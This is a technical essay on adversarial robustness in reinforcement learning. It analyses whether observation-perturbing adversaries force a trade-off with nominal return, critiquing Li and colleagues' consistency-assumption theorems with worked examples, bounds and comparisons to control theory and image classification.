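The factor $2\varepsilon$ appears because the state the agent guards against can be that far from the true one. With $\gamma=0.99$, the fraction in front of $\Delta$ is 19,900, while the total discounted reward is at most $100R_{\max}$. If rewards are never negative, the bound is therefore informative only when $\Delta$ is below about 0.5% of $R_{\max}$. The attacker in the theorem picks whatever looks most harmful under the current value estimates, and a stronger attacker may exist.

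The experiments are more encouraging. On a grid with continuous positions, the agent with memory averaged 163 without an attack, compared with 156.5 for an ordinary deep Q-network. Under a strong gradient-based attack, the agent averaged 176, while the ordinary network averaged −53. Each figure comes from ten episodes with a wide spread, so the agent's higher score under attack does not show that the attack helped it. The agent needed both pessimism and state tracking, since under the same attack it scored −71 with pessimism alone and 46 with state tracking alone.

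For Atari games, Sun and Zheng replaced the history with a diffusion model, a neural network that removes noise from images, and let the agent consider several cleaned-up versions of each frame. This works because small changes to individual pixels mostly produce images that never occur in the game. In Freeway, their two versions scored 28.8 and 31.2 without an attack, compared with 34 for the ordinary network. When a learned attacker shifted pixels by up to 15/255, they scored 28.8 and 28.9, and the ordinary network scored 0. Sun and Zheng acknowledge that their method does slightly worse in the Atari games than earlier robust methods when attacks are weak or absent. They also describe attacks on the agent's beliefs as an open problem, so their returns under attack may be too high.

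A recurrent network can learn what to remember without keeping an explicit set of states. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues trained agents with and without recurrent networks to control simulated robots against an adversary that learned alongside them. For each combination of robot and training method, they trained 21 agents and reported the one with median robustness, giving its average return without an attack and its lowest average return against any of hundreds of attackers.

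| Robot | No memory, no attack | No memory, worst attack | Memory, no attack | Memory, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,559 | 976 | 3,487 | 1,224 |
| Walker2d | 3,138 | 2,213 | 3,920 | 3,219 |
| Ant | 4,894 | 33 | 5,612 | 716 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,417 | 2,170 | 5,766 | 2,485 |

Memory raised both nominal return and return under perturbation on all four robots, as one would expect if it eases the conflict between them. Memory alone isn't sufficient, since the returns of recurrent agents trained without an adversary still fell to −513 on Ant and −886 on HalfCheetah.

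### Sensors that are already noisy

In all the examples above, the agent sees the true state when nobody interferes. Control engineers rarely assume this, and their field has the clearest proofs of a trade-off. *Accuracy Prevents Robustness in Perception-based Control* (Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti, 2019) considers a vehicle that estimates its state from camera measurements. Its estimator predicts the next state, then corrects the prediction by adding the difference between the actual and predicted measurements, multiplied by a fixed gain. The Kalman filter uses the gain that gives the smallest mean squared error when the assumed noise level is right.

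Al Makdah and colleagues measure fragility by how fast the error grows as the noise exceeds its nominal level. For a stable linear system with normally distributed noise, they prove that the lowest achievable fragility falls strictly as the permitted nominal error rises, from the Kalman filter to a gain of zero. An estimator with zero gain is perfectly robust in this sense because it ignores the sensor, just as a constant policy is unaffected by false observations. They point out that their measure averages over possible disturbances, whereas an adversary chooses the worst false reading each time. Their theorem therefore does not cover worst-case return.

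A one-dimensional example shows that the trade-off survives against such an adversary. Let $x$ be normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the sensor add independent normal noise $v$ with variance 0.25. The agent estimates $x$ as $k$ times the reading, and its return is minus the squared error. Without an attack, the error is $e=(1-k)x-kv$, with variance

$$\sigma^2=(1-k)^2+0.25k^2.$$

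This is smallest at $k=0.8$, where it equals 0.20. Now let an adversary who knows $e$ shift the reading by up to 0.5. It always pushes the estimate further from the truth, so the size of the error grows from $|e|$ to $|e|+0.5k$, and the mean squared error becomes

$$\sigma^2+k\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}+0.25k^2.$$

| $k$ | Squared error without attack | Squared error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.200 | 0.645 |
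| 0.7 | 0.213 | 0.592 |
| 0.61 | 0.245 | 0.579 |
| 0.5 | 0.313 | 0.598 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

The best value of $k$ under attack is about 0.61, which raises the nominal error by more than a fifth. Even without a decision boundary or a pair of states that call for opposite actions, the error rises because a slightly smaller $k$ makes almost no difference to the nominal error near its minimum but immediately reduces the damage the adversary can do. Some increase therefore remains however small the permitted shift, although it shrinks quickly. With a limit of 0.05 instead of 0.5, the nominal error rises only from 0.2000 to about 0.2003. More elaborate estimators can't avoid the increase, because multiplying by 0.8 is the only rule with a nominal error of 0.20 and it isn't the best rule under attack.

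In a dynamical system, how much nominal performance is lost to robustness depends on how well the sensors reveal the state and how well the controls can steer it. In *Adversarial Tradeoffs in Robust State Estimation*, Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2021) derive the exact worst-case perturbation of a Kalman filter's measurements. They bound the resulting error from above and below, and link the filter's robustness to the system's observability, meaning how strongly its state shows up in the measurements.

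For control, *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control* (2022) gives an upper bound on the extra nominal cost of a robust controller that can see the state. The bound is proportional to

$$\frac{\sigma_w^2}{g^4\,\nu},$$

where $\sigma_w^2$ is the size of the random disturbances, $g$ is the level of disturbance amplification that the design tolerates, and $\nu$ measures how well the controls reach the system's least controllable direction. The adversary in this result disturbs the motion and leaves the observation alone, so it isn't an SA-MDP result. A follow-up, *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation* (2023), covers controllers that have to estimate the state from measurements, and finds that poor controllability and poor observability make each other's effect on the trade-off worse.

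In the one-dimensional example, how much robustness reduces nominal performance depends on the sensor's own noise. With a perfect sensor, the best nominal choice is $k=1$, which has no error. The same adversary raises its squared error to 0.25, but lowering $k$ to 0.9 raises the error under attack further, to about 0.28. If the agent discounts a perfect reading, it introduces an error of its own, which the adversary can then enlarge. Among estimates of this form, $k=1$ is therefore best both with and without the attack, and robustness requires no loss of nominal performance. The theorem that the ordinary optimal policy is also the best robust one likewise assumes that the agent sees the true state when there is no attack.

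## Proofs that the ordinary optimal policy is also the robust one

In 2024 Li and colleagues proved that the Bellman-optimal policy is an optimal robust policy (ORP) whenever no permitted perturbation changes which actions are optimal. The central argument is short and sound, but it is harder to determine how many tasks meet the condition.

### The assumption and a short proof

For each state $s$, Li and colleagues define an intrinsic neighbourhood, which contains the permitted observations that call for the same actions as $s$ itself:

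$$B^*(s)=\Big\{\hat s\in B(s)\;:\;\arg\max_a Q^*(\hat s,a)=\arg\max_a Q^*(s,a)\Big\}.$$

Here $\arg\max$ means the whole set of best actions, so two states that share a best action still count as different if a second action ties for best in only one of them. The consistency assumption of policy (CAP) is that $B(s)=B^*(s)$ for every state. Li and colleagues take $B(s)$ to be all states within distance $\varepsilon$ of $s$.

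Under CAP, no adversary can make a Bellman-optimal agent err. Whatever observation $\hat s$ the adversary shows, the agent takes an action that is optimal at $\hat s$, and by assumption that action is also optimal in the true state. The agent therefore earns the best nominal value $V^*(s)$ from every state, with or without an attack. No other policy can guarantee more, because a policy combined with an adversary is still just a way of choosing actions in the true states, and no way of choosing them is worth more than $V^*$. In symbols,

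$$V_{\mathrm{wc}}^{\pi}(s)\;\le\;V^*(s)\;=\;V_{\mathrm{wc}}^{\pi^*}(s)\qquad\text{for every state } s \text{ and every policy } \pi.$$

So an ORP exists and is the Bellman-optimal policy $\pi^*$, which means robustness doesn't reduce nominal return. This policy is deterministic and stationary, and neither randomising, which helps in the three-state environment, nor using memory can improve on it.

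Under CAP, the agent gives up no nominal return to be robust, and it also loses nothing to the attack. CAP is not necessary for the first of these results. In the example with positions between 0 and 1, the agent also gives up no nominal return to be robust, although CAP fails near the midpoint and the agent loses a little to the attack.

The argument still holds under a condition weaker than CAP, that for each observation some action is optimal in every true state that can produce it. Without such an action, no policy can keep the full nominal value under attack from every starting state, because on some observation it will sometimes choose a suboptimal action in one of those states. Suppose that L is optimal at positions up to 0.6 and R from 0.4 upwards, so that both are optimal in between, and that readings can be wrong by up to 0.1. CAP fails around 0.4 and 0.6, where the set of optimal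 actions changes, but an agent that switches from L to R when the reading passes 0.5 always acts optimally. A wide region of ties makes robustness easier, even though Li and colleagues count ties among the exceptional cases.

### The operator in the published proof

Li and colleagues reach the result by a longer route, which also leads to their training method. They start from the Bellman equation and change what the agent expects to happen in the next state. Their consistent adversarial robust (CAR) operator takes an estimate $Q$ of the action values and returns a new one:

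$$(\mathcal T_{\mathrm{car}}Q)(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E_{s'\sim P(\cdot\mid s,a)}\Big[\min_{\hat s\in B(s')}Q\big(s',\,\arg\max_{a'}Q(\hat s,a')\big)\Big].$$

The agent arrives in $s'$, the adversary shows it $\hat s$, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimated value at $\hat s$. The formula then uses that action's value in the true state $s'$, which the adversary chooses $\hat s$ to minimise. The agent and the adversary optimise different quantities, $Q(\hat s,\cdot)$ and $Q(s',\cdot)$, so this isn't an ordinary minimax problem and the order of the two steps generally matters.

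The ordinary Bellman update, like the sweeps that compute a fixed policy's worst case, is a contraction, meaning that it multiplies the largest difference between two estimates by at most $\gamma$. Repeated updates therefore converge to $Q^*$, the update's only fixed point, which is an estimate that the update leaves unchanged.

The CAR operator isn't a contraction, because a tiny change in the estimate at $\hat s$ can change which action the agent takes when it sees $\hat s$. Suppose that in $s'$ one action is worth 20 and the other 10, and that the adversary can show the agent $\hat s$ instead. Two estimates agree on the values in $s'$, but at $\hat s$ the first assigns 2 to the better action and 1 to the worse one, and the second swaps these values. The estimates differ by at most 1. The agent takes the better action under the first estimate whatever it sees, but under the second the adversary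 can make it take the worse one by showing $\hat s$. After one update with $\gamma=0.99$, the estimates differ by 9.9 for any action that leads to $s'$.

Li and colleagues' own counterexample has the same structure on the interval from −1 to 1. (They evaluate it at $-\varepsilon/2$, where the adversary can bring about the worse action under both estimates, so the difference vanishes. The example works at $-3\varepsilon/4$.)

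Because the operator is not a contraction, Li and colleagues have to find a fixed point directly. Under CAP, $\hat s$ and $s'$ have the same best actions, so for $Q^*$ the expression inside the minimum equals $\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a')$ for every $\hat s$. The adversary's choice of $\hat s$ therefore makes no difference, and the formula reduces to the Bellman equation. $Q^*$ satisfies that equation, so it is a fixed point.

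They then compare $\pi^*$ with an arbitrary policy $\pi$. Let $L_\pi$ be the operation that averages a value function over the next state and over the action the agent takes there under its strongest adversary. The action values of $\pi$ under attack satisfy $Q_{\mathrm{wc}}^\pi=r+\gamma L_\pi Q_{\mathrm{wc}}^\pi$. Subtracting them from $Q^*$ and rearranging gives

$$Q^*-Q_{\mathrm{wc}}^{\pi}=\gamma\,(I-\gamma L_\pi)^{-1}\,(L_{\pi^*}-L_\pi)\,Q^*,\qquad (I-\gamma L_\pi)^{-1}=I+\gamma L_\pi+\gamma^2L_\pi^2+\cdots$$

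The term $(L_{\pi^*}-L_\pi)Q^*$ is the value $\pi$ loses at one step by not taking a best action. It is never negative, because under CAP $\pi^*$ takes a best action whatever it observes. The series is a discounted sum of the expected losses at all later steps, so it is also non-negative. Therefore $Q^*$ is at least $Q_{\mathrm{wc}}^\pi$ everywhere, which is also the conclusion of the short proof.

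The theorem's other half, which doesn't use CAP, is that if the best action values under attack exist, they are a fixed point of the CAR operator. This is false in general. In the environment that passes through A and then B, always taking R is an ORP. Under this policy, L is worth 1 and R is worth 0.9 in A, while L is worth −10 and R is worth 0 in B. Since L has the higher value in A, the operator has the agent take L whenever it observes A, even when it is really in B. Applying the operator to the value of L in A therefore gives $1-0.9\times10=-8$ instead of 1. The ORP avoids this loss by taking R when it observes A, even though L has the higher value there. The result about the Bellman-optimal policy doesn't depend on this half of the theorem.

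CAP doesn't make $Q^*$ the only fixed point either. Take two states X and Y that the adversary can show as each other, with $\gamma=0.9$. Continuing in X earns 1 and leaves the agent in X, while continuing in Y earns nothing and moves it to X. Quitting ends the episode and earns 0 in X or 0.5 in Y. Continuing is optimal in both states, worth 10 in X and 9 in Y, so CAP holds. But the operator also leaves the following values unchanged:

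| State | Continue: true optimal value | Continue: second fixed point | Quit: both |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Y | 9 | 0 | 0.5 |

With the second set of values, the agent quits when it observes Y, so the adversary can end the episode in X by showing it Y. X is then worth only the next reward, which makes quitting in Y look sensible. If every value starts at zero, the first update produces these values and later updates never change them. The resulting agent earns 0.5 from Y without an attack, although it could earn 9 with or without one.

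Li and colleagues do prove a weaker convergence result. If rewards and transition probabilities change smoothly with the state and CAP holds, repeated updates end within

$$\frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}\,L$$

of $Q^*$, where $L$ combines the rates at which rewards and transitions change. With $\gamma=0.99$, the fraction is $198\,\varepsilon$. The bound is useful when confusable states behave almost identically, which X and Y don't.

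### From an assumption to a weaker adversary

CAP comes close to assuming the theorem's conclusion. Under CAP, attacks never change which actions are right, and the theorem is that an agent that picks the right action in every state is safe from attacks. All the counterexamples in which robustness lowers nominal return use perturbations that CAP rules out.

In 2025 Li and colleagues moved the condition from the environment to the adversary. In their intrinsic state-adversarial MDP (ISA-MDP), the adversary may show only observations in $B^*(s)$. The theorem then holds in every environment with finitely many actions, because the model forbids any perturbation that would mislead an optimal agent. Applied to the earlier examples, the restriction has the following effect on the Bellman-optimal policy:

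| Environment | Nominal return | Worst case, any observation in $B(s)$ | Worst case, only observations in $B^*(s)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car beside an opening or a wall | 8 | −47 | 8 |
| Three states, any start equally likely | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| A or B at random | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Positions, with −10 for L on the right | 10 | 8.8 | 10 |

In the car example and the example with A or B at random, the restricted adversary can't do anything. In the three-state environment, it can only show $S_2$ as $S_3$ and $S_3$ as $S_2$, which is harmless because the agent should stay put in both states.

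A real attacker has no reason to respect this restriction, and would have to know $Q^*$ to do so. The ISA-MDP result is therefore relevant to the original problem only if $B(s)$ and $B^*(s)$ rarely differ. Li and colleagues maintain that the difference is negligible in complex environments, and that the ISA-MDP applies wherever the SA-MDP does. In their 2024 conference talk, they called CAP a "mild" assumption.

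Even on the least generous reading, the theorem helps explain why a policy fails under attack. If a perturbed Pong frame still determines the right action, then some policy loses nothing to the attack, and the collapse of Zhang and colleagues' Pong network must come from errors in what it learned rather than from a conflict between robustness and nominal return. Li and colleagues draw the same conclusion.

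### How many states are exceptional

To argue that exceptions are rare, Li and colleagues prove a theorem about where they lie. Let $S_{\mathrm{nin}}$ be the set of states for which $B(s)\ne B^*(s)$, $S_{\mathrm{nu}}$ the set of states where two or more actions tie for best, and $S_0$ the set of points where $Q^*$ jumps and the optimal action changes. Then

$$S_{\mathrm{nin}}\subseteq (S_{\mathrm{nu}}\cup S_0)+B_\varepsilon,$$

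so every exceptional state is within $\varepsilon$ of a tie or of such a jump. To see why, move gradually from a state towards a permitted observation with different optimal actions. Somewhere on the way the set of best actions changes. If the values vary continuously at that point, the old best action and the new one must be equally good there.

Li and colleagues then argue that both sets are tiny. In smooth environments, such as those governed by physical laws, $Q^*$ is continuous and $S_0$ is empty. Where rewards are sparse, $Q^*$ is continuous almost everywhere, so $S_0$ has no volume. They say that ties can be treated as absent in complex tasks, and conclude from this that $S_{\mathrm{nin}}$ has a volume of about $\varepsilon^d$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions of the state space. This volume would be vanishingly small when $d$ is large.

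The theorem about where exceptions lie is plausible and useful, but it doesn't imply this estimate of their volume. The objection below relies on elementary geometry and is not a published refutation.

Even if a set has zero volume, the region within $\varepsilon$ of it can have a large volume. For a single point in $d$ dimensions, this region has a volume of order $\varepsilon^d$. The boundary between regions where different actions are best is normally a surface of dimension $d-1$, and the band within $\varepsilon$ of it has a volume of about $2\varepsilon$ times the area of the surface.

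Suppose the state space is a ten-dimensional unit cube, L is optimal when the first coordinate is below 1/2 and R when it is above, and the adversary can shift each coordinate by at most $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The exceptional states are those with a first coordinate between 0.4 and 0.6, which fill 20% of the cube. The estimate $\varepsilon^d$ for this fraction is $10^{-10}$. Halving $\varepsilon$ halves the true fraction but divides the estimate by 1,024.

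The share of vulnerable states can be larger when the boundary depends on many coordinates. If the optimal action depends on whether the ten coordinates add up to more than 5, the same adversary can change the sum by up to 1, which is enough to move it across 5 in about 72% of the cube.

The appendices to both papers do contain a proof of the $\varepsilon^d$ bound, under stricter conditions than the main text mentions. If $Q^*$ is continuous and there are only finitely many ties, then

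$$\mathrm{volume}(S_{\mathrm{nin}})\;\le\;C_d\,|S_{\mathrm{nu}}|\,\varepsilon^d,$$

where $|S_{\mathrm{nu}}|$ is the number of tied states and $C_d$ depends only on the dimension and the way of measuring distance. This is correct, and in one dimension it is informative. In an MDP that Li and colleagues use elsewhere in both papers, the state is a number between −1 and 1. Moving left pays on the left of zero, moving right pays on the right, and the two actions tie only at zero. The exceptional states are then those within $\varepsilon$ of zero, a stretch of length $2\varepsilon$, as the bound predicts. So their own example violates CAP, though only on a small set when $\varepsilon$ is small.

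In two or more dimensions, the conditions exclude almost every case in which the best action depends on the state. Suppose the state space is a cube and L is the only best action at one point and R at another. Infinitely many paths join the two points without otherwise meeting, and because $Q^*$ is continuous, each path must pass through a state where two actions tie for best. There are then infinitely many ties, so the bound doesn't apply. If the number of ties is finite, a single action must be optimal everywhere, and robustness is trivial because an agent could earn the maximum return without looking at its observations.

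The same reasoning applies to the suggestion that smooth, complex tasks have neither ties nor jumps. In a state space without gaps, the optimal action can change only at a tie or a jump, so a task with neither has the same optimal action in every state.

Even without continuity, all states share the same set of optimal actions under CAP if the state space has no gaps. Steps no longer than $\varepsilon$ then connect any two states, and under CAP no such step changes the set. In an environment where observations matter, CAP can therefore hold only if the state space consists of separate pieces more than $\varepsilon$ apart. The first result in Li and colleagues' appendix doesn't avoid this. It shows that if $Q^*$ is continuous, CAP holds within some radius of any state without a tie. But that radius shrinks towards zero as the state approaches a boundary where the optimal actions change, while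 an adversary has the same $\varepsilon$ everywhere.

The theorems also assume a finite set of actions, but the 2025 paper covers simulated robots, whose actions are continuous forces. A robot's best action usually changes slightly whenever its state does. If an agent has to output its position, for instance, no two positions share an optimal action. $B^*(s)$ then contains only $s$, so the ISA-MDP adversary can't perturb the state, and every state is exceptional even though there are no ties or jumps. Robustness may still require no loss of nominal return, as in the one-dimensional estimation example with a perfect sensor, but the alignment theorem doesn't establish this.

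### What the Atari frames show

Li and colleagues also give examples from the Atari games Pong, Freeway and RoadRunner. Each example pairs a true frame with one that an attack has altered, and the captions mark how the ball, the cars or the other characters are moving. The altered frame visibly shows the same situation, and Li and colleagues infer from this that the optimal action is the same.

They don't describe how they found the optimal action. They couldn't have computed it from $Q^*$, which they say in their discussion of training is unknown in practice. The examples therefore rest on visual judgement. That judgement is reasonable, since changing a pixel by 1/255 doesn't move the ball, but it covers only a handful of chosen frames, and we can't estimate from it how often exceptions occur.

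The definition is also hard to apply to altered frames. $B^*(s)$ compares the optimal actions in two states of the game, but an altered frame is usually an image the game never produces, so $Q^*$ has no value for it. Robustness depends on whether the same altered frame could have come from two real frames that require different actions. This can happen if the real frames are up to $2\varepsilon$ apart, because the adversary can move each by $\varepsilon$ towards a point between them. If the states are only the frames that occur in the game, two frames $1.5\varepsilon$ apart could require different actions without violating CAP, and an adversary who can produce any image could still make them indistinguishable.

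Atari games probably meet the stricter requirement when $\varepsilon$ is 1/255. When an object moves on the screen, some pixels typically change by much more than 2/255, so an ideal observer could work out which frame the attacker started from. This is a better argument for Li and colleagues' conclusion than the volume estimate. The real frames are a finite set with no volume in the space of all images, so the volume estimate can't show whether exceptions are rare among them.

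The captions suggest a separate limitation, which is that Li and colleagues' agents see one frame at a time. A single frame of Pong doesn't show which way the ball is moving, so two situations that call for different actions may look identical even without an attack. This lowers the best return the agent can achieve, but the loss doesn't come from making the agent robust.

As further support for CAP, Li and colleagues report that their trained agents earn almost the same return with and without an attack. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because any constant policy also earns the same return in both cases. Only the level of the return can indicate whether the agent's actions are near-optimal.

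### The same dispute about image classifiers

Image classification researchers had a similar argument a few years earlier. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) constructed a task in which accuracy and robustness conflict. Each example belongs to class +1 or −1. One feature matches the class 95% of the time. Each of the many other features is normally distributed, with a mean slightly above zero for class +1 and slightly below zero for class −1. These weak features are nearly useless alone, but their average identifies the class almost perfectly. An adversary who can shift every feature by twice the size of that mean can make the weak features of one class look exactly like those of the other.

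They proved that a classifier with accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ without an attack has accuracy of at most $\delta p/(1-p)$ under this attack, where $p$ is the reliability of the strong feature. With $p=0.95$, a classifier that is right 99% of the time without an attack can be right at most 19% of the time under attack. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time in both cases, provided the permitted shift is too small to reverse that feature. The task plays the same role as the environment that is A or B at random, because in both the adversary can make two cases that need different answers look alike.

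Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) replied in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that real image datasets aren't like this. If examples of different classes are always at least $2r$ apart, a classifier can label each input by the class of the nearest possible example. This classifier labels every example correctly, even after any shift smaller than $r$. In four standard datasets, they found that the distance between images of different classes was more than twice the perturbation researchers usually allow. They concluded that the trade-off seen in practice comes from training methods, much as Li and colleagues conclude for reinforcement learning.

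Yang and colleagues could measure the separation because their datasets come with labels, although separation in a sample doesn't guarantee separation among all the images that could occur. To check the corresponding condition in reinforcement learning, researchers would need the optimal action in each state, which they rarely know outside small environments.

A gap between inputs that call for different outputs is also less likely in control tasks than in image classification. The pole in a balancing task can stand at any angle, including the one where the better push switches from left to right, whereas there may be no photographs halfway between a cat and a lorry.

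## How large the cost can be in smooth environments

The consistency assumption fails in almost every task with continuous states, because the optimal action has to change somewhere. But where it changes, the old and new actions often have nearly the same value, so an adversary who swaps them does little damage. How much return an agent can lose by being robust depends on how steeply the optimal values vary between neighbouring states.

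### A bound from the slope of the optimal values

Suppose that $Q^*$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between states, for every action:

$$|Q^*(s,a)-Q^*(\hat s,a)|\le L\,\|s-\hat s\|.$$

The true state is $s$, the adversary shows $\hat s$ at most $\varepsilon$ away, and the Bellman-optimal agent takes $\hat a$, the best action at $\hat s$. Let $a^*$ be the best action at $s$. Going from one state to the other changes each action's value by at most $L\varepsilon$, and at $\hat s$ the action $\hat a$ is at least as good as $a^*$. Therefore

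$$Q^*(s,a^*)\le Q^*(\hat s,a^*)+L\varepsilon\le Q^*(\hat s,\hat a)+L\varepsilon\le Q^*(s,\hat a)+2L\varepsilon.$$

One false observation costs at most $2L\varepsilon$ if the agent acts optimally afterwards. The adversary will also interfere at later steps, but these losses simply add up. If $V_\nu$ is the value of the Bellman-optimal policy under attack, then

$$V^*(s)-V_\nu(s)=\big[V^*(s)-Q^*(s,\hat a)\big]+\gamma\,\mathbb E\big[V^*(s')-V_\nu(s')\big].$$

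The first bracket is at most $2L\varepsilon$, and the second is the same difference one step later. Repeating the argument gives a total loss of at most

$$2L\varepsilon\,(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\cdots)=\frac{2L\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

No policy can guarantee more than $V^*$, so the Bellman-optimal policy's worst-case return is within this amount of the best possible, and the policy loses no nominal return.

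The nominal cost $C$ has the same upper limit. A policy $\pi_R$ with the best worst-case return earns at least as much without an attack as with one, because the adversary is free to show the true state. Under attack it earns at least as much as the Bellman-optimal policy does. Hence

$$J(\pi_R)\ge J_{\mathrm{wc}}(\pi_R)\ge J_{\mathrm{wc}}(\pi^*)\ge J^*-\frac{2L\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $L=1$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the limit is 2, while an agent whose rewards are at most 1 can earn up to 100.

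An $L$ of 1 is a strong requirement, because $Q^*$ includes all future reward. Li and colleagues give one way to find $L$ in their appendix. Suppose that, per unit of distance, the reward changes by at most $L_r$ and the next-state probabilities change by at most $L_P$ in total, and that no reward exceeds 1 in absolute value. Then $L=L_r+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}L_P$ is large enough. At $\gamma=0.99$ this is $L_r+99L_P$. With $L_P=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the bound on the loss is at least 198, which is too large to be useful.

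Most deterministic simulators violate this condition. Two nearby states lead to two slightly different next states, so their next-state distributions don't overlap, however close the states are. For deterministic motion, a better quantity is the largest factor $K$ by which one step can stretch the distance between two states. The Bellman equation then gives $L\le L_r/(1-\gamma K)$, provided that $\gamma K<1$. At $\gamma=0.99$, this formula fails if nearby states can drift apart by slightly more than 1% per step, as two falling poles do. A good controller can stop the drift, so the true $L$ may still be moderate.

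A similar bound holds for adversaries who alter the transition probabilities by up to $\sigma$. Yang, Chen and Chi (2026) show in *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* that the best guaranteed reward per step is then at most $\sigma H_0$ below the nominal optimum, where $H_0$ is the largest difference the starting state can make to an optimal agent's total reward.

### How long the agent stays near a boundary

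The bound assumes the worst loss at every step. The actual loss depends on how often the adversary can fool the agent and how much each mistake reduces the return, and the volume of the vulnerable region predicts neither well.

In a simple example, a point moves 0.05 to the left or right at each step on a line from −1 to 1. At each step it earns 1 minus its distance from 0, so the best policy always moves towards 0. The adversary can shift the observed position by up to 0.05, so it can change the agent's action only when the point is within 0.05 of 0, where the policy switches direction. This band is 5% of the line, but the optimal policy reaches it within 20 steps from anywhere and then stays in it. If the starting points are spread evenly and $\gamma=0.99$, the agent spends 91% of its discounted time there.

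The attack still does little harm. Starting from 0.04, an agent with accurate readings alternates between 0.04 and −0.01, for a return of 97.5. The worst adversary shows −0.01 whenever the point is at 0.04, which makes the agent move right to 0.09. At 0.09 the adversary can't make the point appear to be left of 0, so the agent moves back to 0.04. This cycle repeats and lowers the return to 93.5.

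Each wrong move reduces the return only slightly because its effects disappear quickly. Two steps later the point is back at 0.04 whichever way it went, having spent one step at 0.09 instead of −0.01. A wrong move from a distance $x$ loses about $2x$, so the mistakes that are easiest to cause also lose the least. The total loss is at most about 5 from any starting point, and $C$ can be no larger than that. The general bound is far too pessimistic here. A point that starts further out receives less reward at every step until it reaches 0, so $L$ is about 19 and $2L\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ is about 190.

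Li and colleagues' own example reverses this task by rewarding moves away from 0 on the same line. The point receives a reward equal to its distance from 0 for each move away from 0, and an equal penalty for each move towards it. With the same step size and adversary, the vulnerable band is again 5% of the line and $L$ is again about 19. An agent with accurate readings leaves the band after one step, so this example looks safer than the first task.

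The adversary can stop the agent from leaving the band. When the agent is at 0.04, the adversary shows it −0.01, so it moves left to −0.01. The adversary then shows it 0.04, and it moves back. The return from 0.04 falls from 90.9 to −2.5. Only 5% of starting points lie in the band, so the average loss over all starting points is about 4.7, but an agent that starts inside the band loses its entire return. How often an agent visits a boundary without an attack is therefore not enough to predict the damage, because the attack can change where the agent goes.

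Even this loss doesn't necessarily mean that robustness lowers nominal return. If the point always starts at 0.04, a policy that always moves right earns 90.9 with or without an attack, so $C=0$.

### Cliffs, contacts and sparse rewards

$L$ is huge wherever a small difference in state changes the reward by a large amount. For example, the reward may depend on whether a robot's foot touches the ground or just misses it, or on whether an agent rewarded only at its goal gets there or stops just short. If the value changes by 50 between two positions 0.001 apart, $L$ is at least 50,000. If the value jumps, no finite $L$ exists, so a single jump makes the bound useless even if $Q^*$ is continuous everywhere else.

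Robustness may reduce nominal return only slightly even when $Q^*$ jumps. In the earlier example with random positions and a reward of −10 for one kind of mistake, $Q^*$ jumps at the midpoint, but the nominal return falls by only 1%. The size of the loss depends on whether the agent has room to keep away from the jump.

The earlier example of a point that earns more for staying near 0 shows this if we add an edge at 0.05. Going past the edge ends the episode, and the point earns nothing more. Without an attack, the edge makes no difference to an agent that starts at 0.04. Under attack, the Bellman-optimal agent moves right at the first step and goes past the edge. A policy that switches direction at −0.02 instead of 0 never does, because no permitted shift can make 0.04 look like a position left of −0.02. Without an attack, this policy alternates between −0.01 and −0.06, which lowers its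 nominal return by about 1.

If we add a second edge at −0.05, the point has to alternate between 0.04 and −0.01, moving left from 0.04 and right from −0.01. The adversary can make each position look like the other. A memoryless agent gets its best guarantee by ignoring its readings and moving right about a quarter of the time, but it soon falls with or without an attack.

| Task, starting at 0.04 | Bellman-optimal policy, no attack | Same policy, worst attack | Alternative policy | Alternative, no attack | Alternative, worst attack |
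|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay near 0 | 97.5 | 93.5 | – | – | – |
| Move away from 0 | 90.9 | −2.5 | Always move right | 90.9 | 90.9 |
| Stay near 0, one edge | 97.5 | 1.0 | Switch direction at −0.02 | 96.5 | 91.6 |
| Stay near 0, two edges | 97.5 | 1.0 | Ignore the reading | 2.1 | 2.1 |

In the last row, an agent without memory loses about 95 in nominal return, while an agent that knows its starting point and counts its steps loses none.

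### Bounds on training and on a given policy

Repeated updates of the CAR operator end within $2\gamma\varepsilon L/(1-\gamma)$ of $Q^*$, which is nearly the same expression. This distance arises because each update can add an error of up to $2\gamma L\varepsilon$. The proof twice replaces a value in the true state with the value in the state that the adversary shows, and each replacement contributes half of that error. The error in the first estimate fades slowly, taking about 460 updates to shrink from 100 to 1 at $\gamma=0.99$.

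The remaining error is how far the values learned in training might be from the correct ones. It is not return lost to robustness, since the Bellman-optimal policy loses none under the theorem's consistency condition. With $L=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the error is 1.98. Acting on values with errors of that size could lower the total return by nearly 400, so the theorem alone guarantees nothing about the return.

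Zhang and colleagues proved a different bound in 2020, which needs no smoothness and holds for any policy:

$$\max_s\big[V^\pi(s)-V^\pi_{\mathrm{wc}}(s)\big]\le\alpha\max_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}D_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)\big),\qquad \alpha=2\Big[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big]\max|r|.$$

The total variation distance $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of actions. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never agree. With $\gamma=0.99$ and rewards between −1 and 1, $\alpha$ is 19,802. (The proof seems to omit a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ from one term. With the factor restored, the constant is $2/(1-\gamma)^2$, or 20,000.)

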